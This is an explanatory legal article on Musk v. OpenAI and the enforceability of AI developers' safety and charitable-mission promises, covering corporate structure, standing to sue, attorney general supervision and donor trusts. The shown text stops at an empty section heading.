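# AI safety in the courts: lawsuits over developers' corporate structure and briefs by outside parties

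## OpenAI's structure, the lawsuit and the courts involved

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence have tied their safety promises to their legal structure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. When it later took in investors, it capped their profits and left the charity in control. Its rival Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. Both structures are intended to hold the company legally to its purpose even when abandoning it would be more profitable.

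The main attempt to have a court enforce such a promise is Musk v. OpenAI, which later filings call Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in federal court in California in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

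### Why the founders chose a charity

Much of the founders' early email became evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the case in Oakland, drew on it in her January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had concluded that "someone other than Google" should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people. They feared what such a system might do without restraint, so they agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology.

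The worry was partly about profit, because a company that must earn a return has more reason to release a system before it is safe than a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners to pay. The rest of the worry was about power. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers quoted a 2016 email in which Musk attacked the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought. Two months later, Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. Altman told the jury much the same ten years later, but the person he worried about was Musk, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A charity looks like an answer to this because its directors owe a fiduciary duty, which requires directors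 or trustees to act for the purpose or people they serve and not for themselves.

But a legal form only settles who decides and who gets paid. It does not make the people who decide careful, and a lot depends on what the founding document says. OpenAI (2025) quoted its 2015 certificate of incorporation in a motion asking the judge to end the case before trial. The certificate gave the corporation's purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. It said that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to open source it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable". That clause does not mention safety, which the founders discussed most plainly in their emails. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, changing the purpose to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and replacing the aim of open sourcing with an aim of distributing.

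Founders can also change a company's legal form later. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, as a PBC in March 2023. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* noted at the end of the trial that xAI now belongs to SpaceX, a for-profit company that Musk controls.

### Four structures in ten years

Under the 2015 arrangement, OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, ran the laboratory itself. Its board, co-chaired by Altman and Musk, controlled the whole organization. Employees drew salaries, but nobody held shares, and the certificate of incorporation ruled out organizing the corporation for anyone's private gain.

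OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch and received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in March 2025 that Musk had contributed "$44+ million", but the figure in her January 2026 ruling and the trial reports is about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent.

By 2017 the founders thought that AGI would take more money than donors would give. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". In September he told the others either to do something on their own or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018.

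In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose profits could go to employees and investors. This began the capped-profit structure, in which OpenAI limited investors' returns and a nonprofit controlled the business. OpenAI told the public that the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of returns. The nonprofit, a charity, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, while keeping control of it.

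The caps were high. Gonzalez Rogers set out Microsoft's in the ruling on FindLaw:

- $1 billion in July 2019, for rights to profits of up to $20 billion
- $2 billion in March 2021, for up to $12 billion
- $10 billion in January 2023, for up to $60 billion at first, with the ceiling rising 20 percent a year from January 2025

OpenAI's corporate witness testified that the cap for the whole subsidiary was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in residual returns only once investors had reached it. Musk's lawyers called the cap illusory. That was nearly true in 2019, when OpenAI had almost no revenue and was unlikely ever to reach the cap. By the time of the verdict, AP put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and at that valuation a $250 billion cap would have substantially reduced investors' returns.

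The nonprofit's control was seriously tested once, in November 2023, when its board fired Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats.

Altman had been looking for another structure since at least February 2022, when he shared plans with Microsoft that included ending the nonprofit's formal control. OpenAI publicly announced a version of the plan in December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on stockholders' profits. It would take control from the nonprofit and run its own operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in fields such as health and education. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

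OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, turning its business into a PBC. "The restructuring" refers to the whole process, from the December 2024 plan to this completion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation held about 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest, and that the old caps were gone. The two attorneys general let the change go ahead on agreed terms, some of which concern safety.

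The foundation may have little control over the company in practice. According to Piedmont Exedra, the nonprofit's board and the company's board have the same members except for one person, and the nonprofit's board overruling the company's "seems only a theoretical possibility".

### The parties and their accounts

The plaintiffs were Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who also worked for Musk. The main defendants were Altman, Brockman (now OpenAI's president), OpenAI and some twenty of its affiliates, and Microsoft.

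Musk says that Altman and Brockman persuaded him to fund OpenAI by promising a charity that would put people ahead of profit and share its technology openly. He says they then built a for-profit business on the charity with Microsoft's help and made themselves rich, which he described to the jury as stealing a charity.

OpenAI says that nobody promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew of the plans and objected only because he could not have sole control. It calls Musk, who owns xAI, a "frustrated commercial competitor" who is suing to slow down the market leader.

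Both sides had awkward documents to explain. Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In February 2025, Musk offered $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers, while he was asking the judge to forbid their transfer. OpenAI may well be right about Musk's motives, but they don't settle what Altman and Brockman had promised him, and a donor who is also a competitor can still have a genuine grievance.

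### The case from 2024 to 2026

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He dropped that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. He filed the federal complaint on 5 August 2024. The amended complaint of 14 November contained 26 claims and added xAI and Zilis as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. It also named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant because he had not answered an invitation to join as a plaintiff.

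The plaintiffs then asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct while a lawsuit is pending. Among other things, they wanted to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Musk mainly argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is property that its holder must legally use for a stated charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She called the trust question "a toss-up" on the evidence so far, but offered an early trial on the core claims because she thought the question mattered to the public.

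In April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to end the first phase without a trial, and in January 2026 she denied most of their requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Three claims went to the jury: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense), and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. Musk wanted Altman off the board and the for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted disgorgement (an order to give up gains made through a legal wrong), which Piedmont Exedra put at $134 billion.

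The nine jurors served as an advisory jury, whose finding the judge could adopt or reject. Federal judges rarely use one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). After 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for filing his claims. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She said she had been ready to do so "on the spot", according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

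Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted him as saying that the result set "a precedent to loot charities". Because the second phase of the case is still open, he would ordinarily have to wait for it to finish before appealing, and on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an account by lawyers running to August 2026, recorded no ruling on that request and no notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

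The second phase is mostly about competition law. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, and OpenAI has counterclaims against them. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. Musk's companies have also brought a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, set for trial on 15 March 2027. That case does not concern OpenAI's charitable mission.

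### Trials, judicial review and the supervision of charities

Musk's case was a civil lawsuit, in which one party tries to prove that another has wronged it and asks for money or a court order. The plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Musk claimed standing as a settlor, a person whose gift creates a trust. The judge and jury decide the parties' claims on the evidence the parties produce, and do not investigate whether a company is safe.

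Someone who is not a party to a case can ask to file an amicus brief, a written argument to the court. Its author is called an amicus (plural amici). Former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups asked to file amicus briefs in Musk's case.

In judicial review, a company or citizen argues that a government agency or legislature has exceeded its legal powers, and a judge decides whether it has, usually without deciding what the best policy would be. xAI has brought a challenge of this general kind against a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they train their models on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defense of a lower court's refusal to block the law. Gonzalez Rogers, in Oakland, had no official decision to review, because her case was a private dispute over what some people had promised a donor.

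An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets. States supervise charities because a charity has no owners to complain when its directors misuse its money, and the public it is meant to benefit is too large and scattered to do so. An attorney general can ask questions and negotiate terms without waiting for anyone to sue. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, Delaware's because it is incorporated there and California's because it has its headquarters there.

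An attorney general can also permit a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. Musk and Zilis asked Bonta for relator status, but he had not replied when Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025. She dismissed their claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because the California statute on the subject gave former members of the corporation no right to sue on their own.

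## Who may sue over a charity's mission

A private trust has specific beneficiaries, so if a trustee spends a child's inheritance on himself, the child can sue to get it back. A charity's beneficiaries are usually a group so large and vague that nobody can say who belongs to it. Since 2020, OpenAI's certificate has named "all of humanity" as the beneficiary.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Justice Traynor (1964) explained for the California Supreme Court why a charity's beneficiaries cannot normally sue over its mission. Usually nobody is willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit or fit to speak for the public, so the attorney general sues instead, a practice that goes back to the early common law (law built up by judges case by case).

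The dispute in that case was whether anyone else could also sue. Three trustees of a California college for osteopaths sued the other 23 for turning it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had reviewed the change, concluded that it would not be "detrimental to the public interest", and declined to act. Traynor wrote that this was the wrong test, because people had given the college money for osteopathy and it could not spend that money on another purpose just because that purpose was also useful.

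This reasoning matters for OpenAI because its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit doing other charitable work. That work alone would not defeat a claim that donors had given money for a different purpose.

Traynor let the three trustees sue. Trustees are few, they have a duty to manage the charity, and they are more likely than a state official to know when something has gone wrong. Justice McComb dissented. He thought the legislature had let only the attorney general sue, and that people had presumably relied for ten years on an earlier decision to that effect.

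### Who qualifies under California's statutes

The legislature widened the group who may sue in 1978, when it passed the Nonprofit Corporation Law. Section 5142 of the Corporations Code covers breach of a charitable trust, and section 5233 covers self-dealing, meaning a transaction by the charity in which a director has a material financial interest and to which no statutory exception applies. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Chief Justice Guerrero set out who may sue under each section.

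| Possible plaintiff | Section 5142 (breach of trust) | Section 5233 (self-dealing) |
|---|---|---|
| The charity, or a member suing in its name | Yes | Yes |
| A director | Yes | Yes |
| An officer | Yes | Yes |
| Someone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the trust's assets | Yes | No |
| The attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| A relator | Yes | Yes |

A "member" here is someone with formal rights in the nonprofit, and some nonprofits have no members. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the charity stops using it as agreed.

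Anyone else who sues over self-dealing must name the attorney general as a party. In a trust case, the attorney general has a right to notice and may intervene, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142*.

Debra Turner, a director of a charitable foundation in San Diego, sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Nobody nominated her at the next board election, and the lower courts held that she lost her right to continue the case when she lost her seat. Guerrero disagreed, concluding that a plaintiff has to be a director only on the day she sues, because otherwise the accused directors could end the case by voting her out.

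Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats after firing Altman. If California's statutes applied to them, they could have sued while still directors and continued the suit after leaving, but they could not have started one as directors once they had left.

### How the judge applied the rules to Musk

Musk and Zilis brought the self-dealing claim in OpenAI's name. It failed because both were only former members, and neither was a director, an officer or a relator.

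Musk's trust claim survived. In footnote 11 of her March 2025 order, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that Musk had had no direct connection with OpenAI for several years, so he could sue only if he had an interest in its assets. She then accepted him as a settlor "for purposes of this motion", citing "the modern trend in that direction".

The trend she meant appears in two editions of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and law professors. Section 391 of the Second Restatement allowed suits by the attorney general, a trustee or someone with a special interest in the trust. Section 94 of the Third Restatement explicitly adds the settlor. Restatements are not legislation, so courts can choose whether to follow them.

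Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient and refused to dismiss the trust claim for lack of it. She called it a toss-up whether a trust existed at all, since there was no gift agreement and the emails supported both sides. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that she had found Musk's standing uncertain and had essentially said an injunction would be justified if he clearly had it, but the footnote doesn't support that reading. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, was closer when he told Local News Matters that she saw potential merit in the claim but needed more evidence.

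Fortune (2025) reported that Musk would have no standing if his donations had not created a trust. This is partly right, because without a trust he would be an ordinary donor and not a settlor. But a plaintiff doesn't have to prove his whole case before a court will hear it. If the evidence at trial had shown that there was no trust, Musk would have lost the claim itself, not his standing to bring it.

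The words "for purposes of this motion" left OpenAI room to challenge Musk's standing again, which it did in October 2025. OpenAI argued that Musk could not rely on the Third Restatement and that even a direct donor would lack standing. It added that Musk had not given the cash directly. Some had gone through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it.

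Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments in the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw. Nobody had identified a time when YC.org or a fund failed to pass on Musk's money as directed, and she held that the use of intermediaries had not deprived him of standing. On settlors generally, she relied partly on Traynor's remark that donors have an interest in how a charity uses their gifts, and partly on a 2005 California appeal, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. There, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions. The donor sued when UCLA failed to appoint a qualified person, and the court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

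The UCLA case helps Musk less than it might seem. That donor had stated conditions and chosen a replacement school, which looks a lot like the "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in section 5142, whereas Musk had emails. Gonzalez Rogers's court settled the question of Musk's standing, but the Ninth Circuit could disagree if he appeals. The statute does not mention settlors, and the appeals court could decide that the legislature meant its list to be complete. It may never reach the question, because Musk lost for suing too late.

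### Suing in the state's name

Anyone who does not fit the other categories can apply to be a relator. According to Guerrero, the applicant explains to the attorney general why the case should be brought in the public's name and sends a copy to the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. If the attorney general agrees, the relator provides a $500 bond and guarantees to pay all the costs of the case.

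The attorney general stays in charge of the case. He can rewrite the complaint, must approve any later change to it, and receives a copy of every paper filed. He can also take the case over or drop it at any stage. It is unclear whether a relator who wins can recover lawyers' fees. A relator apparently cannot ask a court to remove a director, because section 5223, which covers removal, has no provision for relators.

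On 14 April 2025 the California attorney general's office refused to let Musk and Zilis sue as relators. OpenAI gave the judge a copy of the decision the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quoted the letter, by Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general. She wrote that the proposed case did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use", and that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome.

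The second reason is stronger, because Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets two months earlier made it hard for him to claim that he wanted nothing for himself. The first reason sounds like the test that Traynor rejected in 1964, when he was asking whether a charity had departed from its purpose. Noble, however, was deciding whether the state should lend its name to a particular plaintiff. That gave her much more discretion, and her refusal was not a finding that OpenAI had kept its promises.

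The office also declined to join Musk's own suit, Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported. Musk's lawyers told the judge that the decision was not final and that they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). They asked the office to reconsider, and by June it had refused. In a letter quoted in MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025), Noble wrote that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration".

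The refusal removed a possible way to revive the self-dealing claim. It did not affect the trust claim, because Musk brought that claim as a settlor and did not need Bonta's permission.

### Petitions to the attorneys general

Several groups that could not have sued wrote to the attorneys general instead, which does not require standing. Either attorney general could have gone to court over the restructuring without Musk.

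Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked Bonta more than once to investigate. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* pointed to Musk's allegation that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. Meta, a competitor, wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, urging him to stop the conversion. The Markup (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported Meta's argument that startups would otherwise enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they began to make money.

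More letters followed in April 2025. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked Bonta to halt the plan, mainly so that the nonprofit would receive a fair price for whatever it gave up.

"Not For Private Gain", an open letter to both attorneys general, followed about two weeks later. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They cared less about the price than about who would control AGI. They argued that no payment could make up for the nonprofit losing control of the company, because the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose much of their power over OpenAI once the nonprofit no longer controlled it. They asked the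 attorneys general to stop the restructuring, make OpenAI disclose more, and keep the nonprofit in charge.

OpenAI replied to Goldman that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic and xAI. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) denied a petition's claims that it had breached a charitable trust and violated its tax-exempt status. It also said the petition's positions were similar to those of OpenAI's competitors.

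By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, the main request in "Not For Private Gain". The letter probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Musk's trial was approaching, Delaware's attorney general had already told the court in a brief that she was reviewing the restructuring, and OpenAI's talks with the two offices were private.

### Delaware's rules

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, which raises the question of what state's law determines who may sue it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs relations between a corporation and the people who run it. The petition to Bonta argued that the doctrine did not apply. Gonzalez Rogers used California law to decide standing.

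The choice between California and Delaware law could matter a great deal to a donor. The decisions that helped Musk most, on the osteopathic college and the UCLA professorship, are Californian, and a Delaware judge would not have to follow them. OpenAI cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, among other cases when it argued against settlor standing. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract "cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert to a for-profit entity".

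Delaware's attorney general does not have this difficulty. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Garrison Lovely that an attorney general's standing comes from statute. He thought it more unusual that an attorney general might actually use that standing.

### A safety nonprofit, a former employee and a large donor

Suppose a nonprofit working on AI safety believes OpenAI has abandoned its mission. It is not a member, director or officer of OpenAI, and it has no claim on OpenAI's assets. It could argue that it has a special interest in the trust, but Gonzalez Rogers read Traynor's concern about harassing lawsuits as mainly a concern about suits by the general public, and a court would probably count the nonprofit as part of that public. Its realistic option is to become a relator. It would answer Noble's objection better than Musk did, because it would want nothing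 for itself. But it would have to pay for the whole case, and an attorney general who found its argument convincing might prefer to bring the case himself.

Neither statute includes employees among those who may sue, though a former employee may know far more than any outside group about what went wrong. A researcher who resigned over safety could not sue, but an officer could if she filed before leaving. Owning stock in OpenAI's business probably would not help a former employee sue, because stock is a claim on the business, not on the charity's assets.

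Former directors might have a stronger case for being allowed to sue under another American Law Institute text, the Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations. Guerrero noted that it would let a former board member sue if she lost her seat for trying to deal with the harm. Toner and McCauley could argue that this happened to them, but California's statutes have no such provision.

A large donor has the best chance of the three, though not because of the gift's size. If a written agreement requires the charity to return the money when it departs from its mission, section 5142 covers the case directly. A donor with only emails and conversations must rely on being a settlor, as Musk did. Neither donor could sue over self-dealing without becoming a relator.

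If donors can sue as settlors, Musk may not be the only one who can. Other people gave roughly $95 million of OpenAI's early contributions, and any of them who attached similar terms to their gifts could make a similar argument.

### Whether more people should be able to sue

The traditional argument for limiting who may sue a charity is that lawsuits cost money the charity should spend on its work. If anyone could sue, people with no stake in a charity could harass it indefinitely. This is a good reason to protect a small foundation, but a weaker one for protecting an organization that controls one of the most valuable companies in the world.

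Rival companies are a bigger worry, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit can slow a competitor down. Musk and Meta both had commercial reasons to want the restructuring stopped, whatever they thought of its legality. The present rules don't keep rivals out, since standing depends on a plaintiff's connection with the charity and not on motive. Musk could therefore sue as a former donor, while a safety group with no business interest could not.

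Separate plaintiffs might also ask for incompatible remedies. The California coalition focused on getting a fair price for the nonprofit's assets, while "Not For Private Gain" opposed the nonprofit giving up control, whatever the price. If supporters of both positions had been able to sue, one side might have won payment for the control that the other wanted the nonprofit to keep. An attorney general can choose between such demands before a case reaches a judge, and can negotiate terms that no single plaintiff would have asked for.

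All of this assumes that the attorney general will act. When Guerrero wrote, California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets. The attorney general's office, also under Bonta, told her court that it could not police them alone and supported Turner's right to continue her case. Its later refusal of Musk was consistent with that position, because Turner had been a director with a duty to the charity and Musk was an outsider with a competing company. Guerrero also quoted the lower court's remark that politics can discourage officials from investigating "respectable trustees and corporate officers".

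The law can let more people sue without giving up all control over the suits. The attorney general already has the right to join a trust case, and when a director sues on a charity's behalf, any money recovered goes to the charity. Former directors who lost their seats for objecting would be a sensible group to add, since there are few of them and they know what happened.

The OpenAI example is weak evidence that the present system is enough. Two attorneys general took an interest and got changes that Musk had failed to get from the judge. But they were dealing with one of the best-known companies in the world, while a billionaire was suing it and a Nobel laureate was signing letters about it. A smaller AI developer could probably drop its charitable purpose with far less chance of anyone in either office noticing.

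## When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

A plaintiff with standing still needs a duty to sue over, and most statements about safety do not create one. If a company writes on its website that it will be careful and then isn't, readers usually can't enforce that promise. A court looks for something firmer, such as a founding document that limits what the company may do, a gift made on certain terms, a signed contract, or a director's duty to serve a purpose, and OpenAI's critics have relied on all four.

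### The certificate of incorporation

Founders create a nonprofit corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate's purpose clause limits the directors in a way that a press release cannot. Lawyers call an act outside the stated purpose *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), and a court can stop it.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, comes with a copy of its 2015 certificate. The certificate's fifth article makes OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the stated purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or another private person. If OpenAI closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government.

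The purpose clause is much looser on safety. The only words that could apply are that the technology "will benefit the public", and they set no standard of care. A director who approved a hasty release could answer that she expected the public to benefit from it.

OpenAI used the word "safe" mostly in other documents:

| Document | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Technology that "will benefit the public" |
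| California registration, 2017 | OpenAI "wants to help the world build safe AI technology" |
| Charter, on its website | An attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
| Main purpose in the certificate as amended in 2020 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Tax filing for 2022 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| Investor agreement, 2023 | Ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed" |
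| Tax filing for 2024 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The registration form included a declaration under penalty of perjury, so OpenAI had reason to word its answers carefully. But the form asked OpenAI to describe its main activity, and an organization can describe what it wants to do without accepting a rule about how to do it.

The tax filings are an even weaker basis for a legal duty. Fortune (2026) tracked their wording and found that by 2021 the mission had become building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. The filing for 2022 added "safely". OpenAI dropped the word from the filing for 2024, which it submitted in late 2025, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The new wording matches the main purpose in the amended certificate, the document that binds the directors, so the change does not show that OpenAI cancelled a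 legal duty. The wording of a tax filing is at most evidence of how the directors understood that purpose.

A court could still read some safety obligation into "benefits all of humanity", because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit anyone. Altman supported this reading when he told Congress in May 2023 that the mission was "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". But people also benefit from getting a useful product sooner, and the certificate leaves the directors to weigh speed against caution. This reading might rule out recklessly risking a catastrophe, but it would be much harder to derive a duty to run a particular test before a release.

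The directors could also amend OpenAI's certificate, because the bylaws it filed in 2017 made them the corporation's only members and gave members the vote on amendments. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, quoted a rule that a charity that amends its purpose this way may spend its existing assets on the new purpose, unless it holds them as a trust or under a restricted gift. Katz observed that accountability to a mission can look empty when a board can rewrite the mission and the charity has no members or donors to object.

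OpenAI had donors, and under Traynor's rule in the osteopathic college case, a gift held in trust keeps its original purpose. If Musk's gifts created a trust, his terms would still apply to the money, whatever the directors did to the certificate in 2020.

### A trust created by a gift

Justice Vogel (2005) listed California's three requirements for a charitable trust in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, the case about the UCLA professorship. The settlor must show an intention to create a trust, there must be property for the trust to hold, and the purpose must be charitable.

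A donor can also restrict a gift by attaching a condition instead of creating a trust. The recipient then owns the money but loses it if the condition fails. The donor can take the money away but cannot make the recipient carry out the purpose, whereas a court can enforce a trustee's duties. When a document is unclear, courts generally prefer to find a trust, partly because forfeiture is harsh and partly because donors usually care more about benefiting the public than about taking the money away from the recipient.

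Vogel still found a conditional contract. The donor and the UCLA Foundation had signed an agreement for the $1 million gift. It named a replacement school, set out who could hold the chair, and required yearly accounts. Vogel added that evidence from outside the document might have led her to a different conclusion later in the case.

In her March 2025 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the preference for trusts. This preference is of limited help to Musk because it favors one kind of restricted gift over another, and OpenAI argued that his gifts had no restrictions.

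Two of the three requirements were easy. Musk had given money, and OpenAI was a charity. His intention was the hard part, since no gift agreement existed and the judge had to look for one in these emails:

- **June 2015:** Altman described his plans, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all."
- **December 2015:** Musk congratulated the founders on their start and told them that they were outgunned but had "right on our side".
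- **February 2016:** Musk told Altman to do whatever it took to hire the best people, because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".
- **March 2016:** Brockman described the organization's altruistic aims. Musk replied, "Sounds good."
- **April 2016:** Musk called AI a double-edged sword that people should approach with caution, and wrote that no single company or person should control it.
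- **August 2017:** Zilis told Musk about a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing. He asked her to encourage them to "go start a company".
- **September 2017:** Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment, and Altman assured him of his enthusiasm for the nonprofit.

Musk also submitted posts from X, his social media site, complaining about OpenAI's conduct. He wrote them in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what he intended when he gave the money.

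The test is what the settlor showed he intended, and in the early emails Musk mostly approved of what other people had written. "Agree on all" could mean that he was giving money on the terms Altman had just described, or it could be an ordinary reply to a plan he liked. The September 2017 exchange comes closest to a condition. Musk could not use it to impose new terms on money he had already given, so at best it shows what everyone had understood from the start.

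OpenAI argued that there was no evidence that anyone had "solicited his donations subject to these commitments". The judge disagreed, citing "highly suggestive" emails in which Altman and Brockman reassured Musk about their motives when he seemed upset. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, which suggests he may not have believed his gifts ruled it out. She concluded that he was about as likely as not to prove a trust, which was not enough for an injunction.

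On the emails alone, that seems slightly generous to Musk. The UCLA donor got a signed agreement for a $1 million gift, and Musk could have asked for one before giving roughly 40 times as much. His best reply is that he needed an agreement less because OpenAI's certificate already dedicated its property to charity.

Another problem is that, even if Musk had proved a trust, its terms might have covered who owned the technology and who profited from it, with little about how carefully OpenAI had to build it. Only one email on the judge's list, from April 2016, has much about caution, and she did not record whom Musk was writing to. The others are about altruism, competition with DeepMind and staying a nonprofit.

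### Contracts with donors and investors

A contract is a set of promises that the parties exchange, and normally only they can enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers also thought it debatable whether Musk's emails amounted to a contract, for much the same reasons. None of the three claims that went to the jury was a contract claim.

OpenAI's firmest written commitments to safety were in its agreements with investors. In a tax filing, OpenAI (2020) quoted the cover sheet of its subsidiary's partnership agreement, which advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The agreement put the duty to develop safe AGI for everyone's benefit, and to follow the Charter's principles, ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed an investor company in the OpenAI group, opens with nearly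 the same notice.

These terms mainly protect OpenAI from its investors. If OpenAI delayed a model for a year because of a worrying test result, an investor who sued over the lost profits would have to explain why the agreement he signed should not count against him. This protection is useful because managers who fear such a lawsuit may release a product too early.

If OpenAI rushed the model out to please investors, they could complain that it had put profit ahead of the mission, but they would have little reason to, because they would be making the profit. The public is not a party to the agreement. The nonprofit could insist on the terms because it controlled the business, but enforcement would then depend on the nonprofit's directors.

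The parties to a contract can also agree to change it. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) described a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that gave Microsoft no right to AGI technology. Altman had listed the nonprofit's control of AGI among the safeguards he described to Congress. Press reports cited in the letter said the two companies were discussing whether to remove the restriction, which they could do without anyone else's permission.

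### Directors' duties in Oberly v. Kirby

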